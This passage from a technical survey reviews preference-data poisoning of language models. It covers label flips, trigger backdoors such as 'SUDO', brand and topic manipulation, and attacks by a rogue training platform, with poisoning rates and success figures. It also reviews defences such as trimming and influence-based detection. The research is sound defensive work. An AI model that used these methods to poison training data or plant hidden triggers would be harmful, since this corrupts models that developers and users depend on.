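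*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* restores a dependence on $\varepsilon$ without uniform coverage, and for general policy classes instead of linear ones, but its attacker is weaker because each label is corrupted independently with the same probability. With 10,000 comparisons and $\varepsilon=1\%$, independent corruption changes the probability of each label by at most one percentage point. An attacker who picks labels can instead reverse 100 of them on one subject, which makes the root-mean-square change across all 10,000 comparisons 10 percentage points, or $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

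| Result | Attacker | Coverage | Corruption term grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Chooses labels | Every direction | $\varepsilon/\xi$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Chooses labels | Good policy | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Mandal and colleagues | Chooses labels and features | Every direction | nearly $\varepsilon/\xi$ |
| Mandal and colleagues | Chooses labels and features | Good policy | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, or $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with a different condition |
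| *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* | Corrupts labels independently | Good policy | $\varepsilon$ |

It is still open whether $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is the best possible against an attacker who chooses labels. The known lower bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

Zhou and colleagues' analysis of DPO requires the data to cover every policy in the class, because DPO has no pessimistic step. That requirement is often much harder to meet, and they cite work showing that standard DPO can't avoid it. Their analysis therefore favours RLHF, while Nika and colleagues' favours DPO. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because Zhou and colleagues' result depends on pessimism, which the usual RLHF pipeline lacks, and Nika and colleagues' depends on a penalty that the usual DPO lacks.

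All these bounds concern average reward, which can hide a targeted attack. If one subject makes up 1% of prompts and an attacker completely reverses the model's behaviour on it, the gap in average reward may be only 1% of the largest possible loss.

### Privacy noise before or after an attack

A preference can reveal something personal, such as an annotator's politics or attitude to financial risk. Randomised response protects annotators by flipping each label with a known probability before it is stored. That probability is $1/(1+e^\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the privacy level, usually written $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\eta$ gives more privacy because each label is more likely to be flipped. The probability is 27% at $\eta=1$ and 38% at $\eta=0.5$.

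Zhou and colleagues correct for these flips with a loss equivalent to rDPO, which multiplies the signal in each label by

$$c=\frac{e^\eta+1}{e^\eta-1}$$

The factor $c$ is 2.2 for $\eta=1$ and 4.1 for $\eta=0.5$. The correction also multiplies random error by $c$, so the developer needs $c^2$ times as much data for the same precision, which is 4.7 times as much when $\eta=1$.

Corrupted labels do more damage if the attacker changes them after the privacy step than before it. If the attacker changes a label before the privacy step, random flipping in that step shrinks the label's average effect by a factor of $c$, and the correction restores it. The corruption term in the bound stays at $\varepsilon$. If the attacker changes the label afterwards, the correction still multiplies its effect by $c$, although no flipping has shrunk it. The corruption term becomes $c\varepsilon$, so with $\eta=1$,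 100 false labels do as much damage as 216 would have done before the privacy step.

An annotator who lies to an honest randomising program is therefore less dangerous than someone who edits the stored labels. An annotator who can bypass the program and submit a label directly is as dangerous as the editor. Zhou and colleagues believe the factor $c$ is unavoidable under uniform coverage, since it also appears, with a matching lower bound, in the simpler problem of estimating a mean. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* finds the same difference between $\varepsilon$ and $c\varepsilon$ for general policy classes, using an algorithm that doesn't need to know whether labels were corrupted before or after randomisation.

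Zhou and colleagues also tried both orders on GPT2-large, using 1,697 comparisons between high-risk and low-risk financial advice that GPT-4o had written. They corrupted 10% of the labels at random, trained with rDPO, and had a Llama 3 model compare the results with the model from before preference training:

| Privacy level | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, privacy first |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta=1$ | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
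| $\eta=0.5$ | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The direction agrees with the theory, but the gap at $\eta=1$ is smaller than the variation between the five training runs. Adding privacy first also leaves more wrong labels in the dataset, about 44% instead of 40% at $\eta=0.5$. This is because the simulated attacker never corrects a wrong label, while random flips added after the attack correct some of the corrupted ones.

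### What could fail for a neural network

Most of these results treat the features as fixed and known. A neural network learns its features from the data the attacker has corrupted, so coverage can change during training and there may be no useful minimum $\xi$. The $2\beta$ limit on how far a flip can shift the gradient also no longer applies.

Part of the flip bound still holds for neural networks. The gradient can be zero at particular parameters only if the shifts calculated there cancel $g^\dagger$, so dividing the length of $g^\dagger$ by the length of the largest shift gives a minimum number of flips for that one target. But many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same harmful behaviour, and ruling out one of them does little to rule out the others. Without strong convexity, training may also end at parameters other than the target.

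The amplification of corruption after a privacy step is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the loss correction, not the model's structure. The full guarantee in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* still assumes that the policy class contains the true solution and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The conclusion most likely to fail is that the number of injections an attacker needs grows linearly with the size of the dataset. It assumes that honest comparisons counteract the injected ones, which happens only if the model represents the attacker's target with features that also vary in the honest data. A network can learn a separate internal feature for a rare trigger phrase. If it does, the honest comparisons have almost no effect on the attack, which is then closer to the case in which 33 injections were enough for a dataset of any size.

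## What poisoning experiments on language models found

In theory, an attacker may need anywhere from a few dozen comparisons to several times the honest dataset, depending on how strongly the honest data conflict with the attack. Experiments on language models found a similarly wide range. Models got worse in general only when a quarter or more of the comparisons had wrong labels. Changing one trait of a model's answers, or how it treated one subject, required corrupting 1% to 6% of the comparisons. Making a trigger word or phrase in the prompt switch on a behaviour required the least, as little as 0.5%.

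Most of these experiments used small open models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to today's leading systems.

### Making a model worse in general

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tested whether flipped labels alone could make a model harmful. The researchers used the "harmless-base" part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a set of 42,537 comparisons in which annotators chose the less harmful of two responses. They flipped some of the labels, left the prompts unchanged, and trained Mistral 7B on the altered data with DPO.

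Flipping a quarter of the labels, chosen for their effect on training, did about as much damage as flipping half of them at random, which leaves no preference for the model to learn. The chosen flips still required more than 10,000 false labels, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. This kind of attack is also hard to hide, because the model behaves badly on ordinary prompts and any routine safety test would show it.

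### Changing one trait or subject

An attacker needs fewer labels to change a behavior that the honest comparisons barely constrain. In *RLHFPoison*, one of the earliest such studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which raises costs because companies charge by the token. They used LLaMA-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons with labels for harmlessness. In the main attack, they flipped 5% of the labels, choosing pairs in which the longer response had lost but the two were about equally safe. For comparison, they also chose pairs at random from all those in which the longer response had lost.

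| Training labels | Average answer | Reward model's safety accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 tokens | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, random choice | 74 tokens | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, main attack | 86 tokens | 69.0% | 9.9% |

The main attack made answers 36% longer but lowered the reward model's safety accuracy by only one percentage point, which a developer could easily dismiss as chance. The reward model scored the longer of two test responses higher 50% of the time, up from 42% with clean labels. It had lost a mild preference for short answers without gaining a general preference for long ones, and that was enough to change the policy noticeably.

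In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which is built from Reddit votes, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They injected comparisons that favoured positive or negative mentions of a particular company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. Their reward model had 3 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Injected comparisons | Accuracy on honest pairs, before and after | Planted answer beats honest winner, before and after |
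|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 (4.6%) | 71.8%, 71.8% | 22%, 88% |
| SHP | 3,500 (1%) | 72.6%, 72.7% | 65%, 90% |

The standard accuracy test did not detect the attack at all. Few honest comparisons are likely to mention Coca-Cola, so few labels opposed the planted preference, and the reward model could learn it without changing its other judgements.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy using best-of-N, in which the policy writes several answers and learns from the one the reward model scores highest. After three rounds, they judged the attack successful in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. In ten of the 12 combinations with positive sentiment, the policy praised the target in at least 95% of its answers. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five combinations they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

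The researchers also added the planted answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, so preference data alone did not cause these results. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean policy already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. The most successful attacks would also be obvious to anyone who read the output, because the policy praised the target even when the question was unrelated.

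The attack may also come from the company or software that runs the training. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) simulated a platform that searches a customer's dataset for comparisons on a chosen subject and flips their labels. They used 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech.

Flipping a quarter of the hate-speech labels, or 6% of the dataset, lowered the accuracy of a small reward model, DistilBERT, from 65.7% to 63.7%. Flipping all of them lowered it to 59.1%. With GPT-2 as the reward model, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.6% when a quarter were flipped and to 63.4% when all were. A customer would probably not notice the drop, because the platform would report only the corrupted model's accuracy and the customer would have no clean model to compare it with.

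Entezami and Naseh used these reward models to train three GPT-2 policies with 117 to 762 million parameters. Policies trained with corrupted reward models tended to score lower on a clean reward model, even when only a quarter of the hate-speech labels had been flipped. The size of the difference varied irregularly between models, and the scores don't measure how often the policies produced hate speech.

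### Behaviour tied to a trigger

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, introduced the trigger attack that most later studies build on. They took comparisons from harmless-base, added a secret word to the prompt and flipped the label so that the harmful response won. The goal was a model that behaves safely until a user types the word, and then answers any harmful request. This table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reward model, meaning how often it scored the harmless response higher:

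| Poisoned share | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A model that reversed all its usual judgements when the trigger was present would score about 26%, so the reversal was almost complete at the 5% poisoning rate. Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell below that of the clean model. Results were similar for a 13-billion-parameter model.

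The policy was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used at this stage, and the trigger worked only when they had poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100. The attacker doesn't choose the responses during PPO, so the policy itself has to produce harmful answers to triggered prompts before the reward model can reinforce them. The experiment also assumed that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO, so that the trigger appears during the policy's training. An attack limited to one topic, murder, succeeded with 3% of the comparisons poisoned but had little effect on other topics.

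### Why a trigger needs so few comparisons

The reward model is easy to corrupt because the trigger never appears in the honest data. Suppose a linear reward model gives harmlessness a weight of $a$ on ordinary prompts and $a+b$ on prompts with the trigger. If 90% of honest labels favour the harmless response, $a$ is 2.2. To reverse the preference on triggered prompts, the attacker needs $a+b=-2.2$, so $b=-4.4$.

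Only the training penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}b^2$, opposes the change in $b$, as with any feature that never varies in the honest comparisons. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty pulls against the change with a strength of 4.4 at the attacker's target, and each planted label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.1. So 44 planted comparisons are enough, regardless of the size of the honest dataset. Reversing the preference on ordinary prompts would require flipping 80% of all the labels, or about 34,000 in harmless-base.

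The planted comparisons have high leverage because they are the only ones in which the trigger varies. A real network also has to learn to recognise the trigger, which may be why a full reversal takes more than 44 examples.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a model trained with squared error, in which the poisoned share of the data and the trigger's strength can vary separately. It shows that a larger poisoned share increases the weight the model gives to a weak trigger but can reduce the weight it gives to a strong one. A larger share also weakens what the model learns from the honest data, which would make the attack easier to notice.

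A trigger that is common in ordinary prompts should work less selectively. In their study of answer length, Wang and colleagues tried one such trigger, questions that begin with "How". The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of other questions.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared triggers more directly. They poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a model trained with DPO would mention Tesla when it saw the trigger. The table shows how many percentage points each trigger added to the share of answers that mentioned Tesla:

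| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "please" | 7 | 3 |
| "What do you think?" | 6 | 65 |
| "take a nap" | 85 | 96 |
| "SUDO" | 97 | 99 |

Phrases that fit naturally into a conversation worked less well as triggers than phrases that looked out of place. Honest labels that contradict the poisoned ones can't fully explain this, because honest comparisons rarely mention Tesla, whether or not the prompt contains "please". An unusual phrase is probably also easier for the network to distinguish from the rest of the prompt.

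### How much results vary between models

Fu and colleagues used "What do you think?" as the trigger in their main tests, which covered 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They tried to make the models mention two brands and two political subjects. On average, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the planted subject by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the planted subjects about as often as clean models did, so a test on ordinary prompts would usually miss the attack.

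They also poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, on a scale where clean models scored about 63, and honesty by less than 12 points. In another test, they marked poisoned prompts with the years 2024 and 2025 and clean ones with 2022 and 2023. The models also became less helpful on prompts marked 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training. Removing known trigger phrases from user prompts would therefore not make such a model safe.

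For Llama-3-8B, Fu and colleagues fitted $\log f=143r-7.4$, where $r$ is the poisoned share and $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla. The formula gives 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% when $r$ is 1% and 4.5% when $r$ is 3%. Each added percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, but the frequency starts so low that the first few points have little visible effect. For this trigger, the formula therefore seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect.

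Fixed phrases also make weak triggers in practice, because users rarely type them by accident. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give harmful answers whenever an angry user made a violent request, whatever the wording. They poisoned 1% of harmless-base with a varied set of angry remarks and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO. The model then gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with new angry remarks.

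That figure overstates the effect of the attack. A model poisoned with a single rare word also gave harmful answers to 48% of the same angry requests, although its poisoned examples did not involve anger. The angry training examples therefore account for roughly 24 percentage points of it. Both models gave harmful answers to about 24% of ordinary prompts, so that rate would not help a developer tell which trigger an attacker had planted.

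A model can also learn the planted preference without reliably acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs on HH-RLHF in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. The share of poisoned pairs in which the model gave the planted winner a higher probability than the loser rose during training from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. Yet on new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. Both models still improved on the ordinary HH benchmark.

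The paper suggests that this happens because DPO compares two responses and doesn't directly make the winner likely. If a model gives the planted winner a probability of one in a million and the loser one in ten million, it has learned the label but will almost never write either one.

Some attacks do not require any false labels. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studies an attack on models that take images as well as text. The attacker changes the training images in ways people can't see and leaves the preference labels correct, so rechecking the labels would not reveal the attack. The paper reports high success rates with small budgets on four models, with little effect on their normal behaviour.

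### Reward models and DPO on the same data

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same dataset and kind of trigger attack as Rando and Tramèr, but trained with DPO instead of a reward model and PPO. They had to poison 4–5% of the dataset when they chose comparisons at random, about as much as Rando and Tramèr did. They report that 0.5% was enough when they chose the comparisons on which a clean DPO model had the largest margins.

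The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The reward gap is how much lower a clean reward model scored the answers when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned share | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, chosen | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
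| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the comparisons did as much as poisoning a random 4% when measured by GPT-4's ratings, and somewhat less when measured by the reward gap. The share an attacker needs to poison also depends on the model. For Mistral 7B, the reward gap was only 1.6 with 0.5% of comparisons selected, but 4.6 with 1%. A smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data each made the attack more effective.

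Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists attacks that select which comparisons to poison because it learns in two stages. But Rando and Tramèr found that a similar selection gave no consistent benefit even in the reward model, before PPO began. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 49% when they poisoned the pairs with the largest reward differences and 43% when they poisoned random pairs. At 3% the order reversed, with 29% for the selected pairs and 38% for random ones.

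The loss function can't explain the difference either, because DPO and the reward model both use the Bradley–Terry loss. With fixed features, flipping a label shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the margin, so choosing comparisons by their margin can help an attacker only if it also finds responses with more useful feature differences. The two experiments also measured different things, since one counted how often a reward model ranked pairs correctly and the other rated the text a policy wrote.

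Dutta and colleagues ran both training methods in one study, which makes for a better comparison. These are the shares of triggered violent requests that Gemma-2B answered harmfully:

| Trigger | Poisoned share | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Rare word | 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Angry remarks | 1% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Angry remarks | 10% | 75.5% | 68.5% |

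DPO was more vulnerable in three of the four tests, by five to eight percentage points. This is far from the tenfold difference in budget that the 0.5% figure seems to imply. The attacks on PPO also worked at 1% poisoning, below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. But Dutta and colleagues poisoned and tested only violent requests, so their attack was closer to one on a single topic.

### No test yet separates cardinal from ordinal objectives

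Fu and colleagues came closest to testing the training objective itself. They poisoned HH-RLHF and trained Llama-2-7B on it with five losses, including SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The scores below are averages for helpfulness and harmlessness, measured against a model trained on clean data with the same loss.

| Loss | Fall in score with the trigger | Change in score without it |
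|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

The trigger had the least effect on IPO, which Fu and colleagues call the most resilient loss. This is consistent with the theory that IPO fits only a modest gap between the responses in a pair, even when every label for that pair agrees. But IPO also changed the most on ordinary prompts, so the poison did not affect it less across the board. The other four losses are within 2.4 points of one another, and the results have no error bars. rDPO, which corrects for random label flips, gave almost no protection against these deliberate ones.

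All five losses depend on the size of a margin. None fits numerical ratings or uses only the order of responses. The other experiments train either a Bradley–Terry reward model or DPO, so they don't test these cases either. The claim that ordinal objectives limit the damage from corrupted labels therefore rests on theory and on simulations with votes and rankings. A direct test would train a rating model, a Bradley–Terry model and a Nash policy on the same poisoned responses, with each method's penalty set so that all three perform equally well on clean data.

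### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that larger datasets were not harder to attack during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Most of the other studies in this section report the poisoned share of the data, which suggests that larger datasets are harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. Some documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

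With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The amount of clean text made little difference, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

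In the fine-tuning tests, however, almost all the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests. The number of safety examples, which show refusals of harmful requests, always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The tests therefore show that adding unrelated data doesn't weaken an attack, but not whether adding more safety examples would. The linear model predicts that more safety examples would also do little against a trigger that none of them contain.

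The number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their share for reward models too. Rando and Tramèr used 212 comparisons to reverse many of a reward model's judgements when the trigger was present, which is close to Souly's 250 documents. But they kept the dataset size fixed, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the share. Baumgärtner and colleagues had similar success with 1% of a large dataset and 4.6% of a small one, which is weak evidence that the number matters more. Their two datasets also differed in content, in the number of injected comparisons and in how far the clean reward model already favoured the planted answers.

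There is more reason for doubt about the final policy. During pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the poisoned text itself, whereas a preference label only ranks two responses. The BenchDoor experiments show that a model can learn the ranking without producing the behaviour. PPO adds another obstacle because the policy must be trained on triggered prompts often enough to learn what the reward model rewards. If a developer draws a fixed number of prompts from a growing dataset, fewer of them will be the attacker's.

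One result from Rando and Tramèr suggests the same thing. Two passes of PPO with 3% of the data poisoned had a weaker effect than one pass with 5%, even though the policy saw more triggered prompts. They infer that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the policy sees. But repeating the same prompts is not equivalent to adding new ones, so the question remains open until someone holds the number of poisoned comparisons fixed and varies the number of unpoisoned ones.

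## Finding and removing harmful comparisons

Developers can delete potentially harmful comparisons instead of changing the loss. Some methods delete comparisons whose labels look wrong. Others delete the comparisons that would do the most damage if their labels were wrong, without judging whether they are. Looking for wrong labels wastes less good data when it works, but an attacker can evade it by choosing flips that look right. The second approach is harder to evade for an attacker who can only flip labels, because flipping a label doesn't change how far apart the two responses are, and that distance largely determines how much damage the flip can do.

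### Trimming by potential damage

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, which rank comparisons by potential damage. The flip-impact score of comparison $i$ is the length of the gradient shift that a flip causes under log-linear DPO:

$$s_i=\beta\|v_i\|$$

Flipping a label reverses the sign of the feature difference $v_i$ but doesn't change its length, so the attack leaves every score unchanged. Trim-K deletes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the remaining $N-K$. The developer sets $K$ to the largest number of flips the attacker could have made.

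Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the comparison at rank $r\le K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. This is almost the same as deleting the first $K$ comparisons when $\tau$ is small, and almost the same as ordinary DPO when $\tau$ is large. In the main test, $K$ was 48,000 and $\tau$ was 20,000, so the weights rose from 0.09 for the highest-scoring comparison to almost 1 for the 48,000th.

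Deleting data introduces an error of its own. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data with the gradient on the full, clean data, and split the difference into two parts. The bias from the defence would exist even if every label were correct. The surviving attack is the effect of the flips that trimming missed. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming, the total difference is at most

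$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{bias from the defence}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

Suppose ten of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.1, and $K=10$. Trimming cuts the largest possible effect of the attack from 0.02 to 0.001, but the limit on the bias is 0.021. The total limit is therefore 0.022, slightly worse than the 0.02 for DPO with no defence. The total is worse for any dataset, because the bias term includes $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, the most that $K$ flips can do to undefended DPO.

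The formula therefore can't show that trimming helps. Trimming can still help in practice, because the actual bias may be far below its limit. The bias is zero if the deleted comparisons have the same average gradient as the full dataset.

### How well trimming works

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The policy was a linear model on fixed text features rather than a full language model. They measured damage as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy that DPO learns from clean data and the policy under test, computed over 100 candidate responses per prompt.

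The experiments used three attacks: random label flips, flips of the highest-scoring comparisons, and a targeted attack. The targeted attack used flips selected to move the model about as far from the reference as training on uncorrupted labels would, but in the opposite direction. Some runs added a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference parameters.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
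|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall from 0.155 to 0.018, was against an attack that flipped exactly the comparisons Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, since deleting the same comparisons from a clean dataset also gives 0.018.

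The targeted attack was harder for Trim-K, which deleted only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped labels (42%). It also deleted 27,768 correct labels, so the share of flipped labels fell only from 30% to 25%. With Trim-K alone, the policy ended up further from the clean one than with no defence. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296, and adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.1176, so most of the protection came from the penalty.

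WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for data that differ from the conditions of use, did even better against this attack, diverging by 0.103 and 0.107. But they also diverged by about 0.09 on data that had not been attacked.

Trimming does some harm whether or not an attack occurs, so it makes less sense when the attack is small. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. The figures below measure divergence over two candidate responses, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

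| Labels flipped | SHP: DPO | SHP: Trim-K with penalty | HH-RLHF: DPO | HH-RLHF: Trim-K with penalty | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

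With 5% of labels flipped, the defence at least doubled the divergence. This is a serious limitation, because the attacks that changed one trait or planted a trigger in language models corrupted at most about 6% of the comparisons. Trim-K without the penalty did no better than ordinary DPO in any of the 12 cases. Yang and colleagues also didn't test attacks confined to one subject or trigger, whose effects an average can hide.

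If $K$ is smaller than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies. If $K$ is too large, the method discards good data. On clean data, assuming 48,000 flips led to a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

The choice of $K$ mattered little once the penalty was in place. With 20% of labels flipped, the divergence on Stanford Human Preferences stayed between 0.036 and 0.039 for assumed shares from 0 to 32%. Without the penalty, it rose from 0.074 to 0.089 as the assumed share grew. Yang and colleagues also used a clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have, to pick the best $K$ for plain Trim-K. In eight of nine runs, the best value was zero, or no trimming.

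The guarantee doesn't hold for a small neural network on fixed text features. In a test of such a network with 30% of labels flipped, the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.141, and Trim-K reduced it further to 0.115. The effect of a flip changes as this network trains, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence to 0.106.

### Estimating a label's influence in a large model

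To find labels that look wrong, developers need something to judge them against. One approach uses a small validation set of trusted comparisons and asks whether each training label makes the model better or worse on it. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on comparison $i$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the average gradient on the validation set, giving comparison $i$ more weight changes the validation loss at the rate

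$$-\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

A positive value suggests that the label is harmful. The difficulty is the size of the curvature matrix, $H$. Developers often use low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes only a small set of added parameters, but even then there can be 42 million of them. $H$ would then have about $1.8\times10^{15}$ entries, far too many to store or invert.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compute only the product $x=H^{-1}g_{\text{val}}$, without building the matrix $H$. They solve $Hx=g_{\text{val}}$ with the conjugate-gradient method, which improves a guess for $x$ step by step. Each step requires only the product of $H$ with one vector, which ordinary backpropagation software can compute. They add 0.01 to the diagonal of $H$ to keep the problem numerically stable.

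Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start from an existing approximation called DataInf:

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{g_ig_i^{\top}}{\lambda+g_i^{\top}g_i}\right)$$

Each term in the sum, divided by $\lambda$, is the exact inverse of $\lambda I+g_ig_i^{\top}$, a simple estimate of the curvature from one comparison. DataInf averages these inverses to approximate the inverse of the average matrix. This reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients.

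Min and colleagues also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They shuffle its entries, apply a random projection and sum the entries in groups, which roughly preserves the dot products. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours.

The crudest approximation replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, so the influence is the dot product of two gradients. For DPO, a label looks harmful if it moves the model in the opposite direction from the validation labels. This ignores how much the other comparisons limit that movement.

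### Biased labelers

Min and colleagues tested whether influence could expose labelers with a consistent bias. They made two corrupted versions of a dataset of 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's HH data, flipping 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response in one and 4.17% to favor the more flattering response in the other. They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each. To find the length bias, they used 2,629 validation comparisons in which the better response was short. To find the flattery bias, they used 171 in which the better response was objective.

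Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. The influence-based detector scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while detectors based on the model's uncertainty or on distance from the validation data scored about 0.6. It also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same rate of false alarms.

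Deleting every flagged label would still waste a lot of data. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 might catch 70% of the flips while wrongly flagging 25% of the other labels. In the length test, it would flag about 690 flipped labels and 3,500 unflipped ones.

The method also depends on knowing which bias to look for. Fifty validation comparisons were enough if they matched the training data and the bias. With a validation set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC dropped to 0.62.

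Influence also worked on labels that nobody had deliberately flipped. Human judges examined the 100 original HH labels that the length test ranked as most harmful, and 100 random ones:

| Labels | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The flagged labels were wrong more than three times as often as the random ones. But even at the top of the list, fewer than half were wrong, so the scores are better for choosing which labels a person should recheck than for deleting labels automatically.

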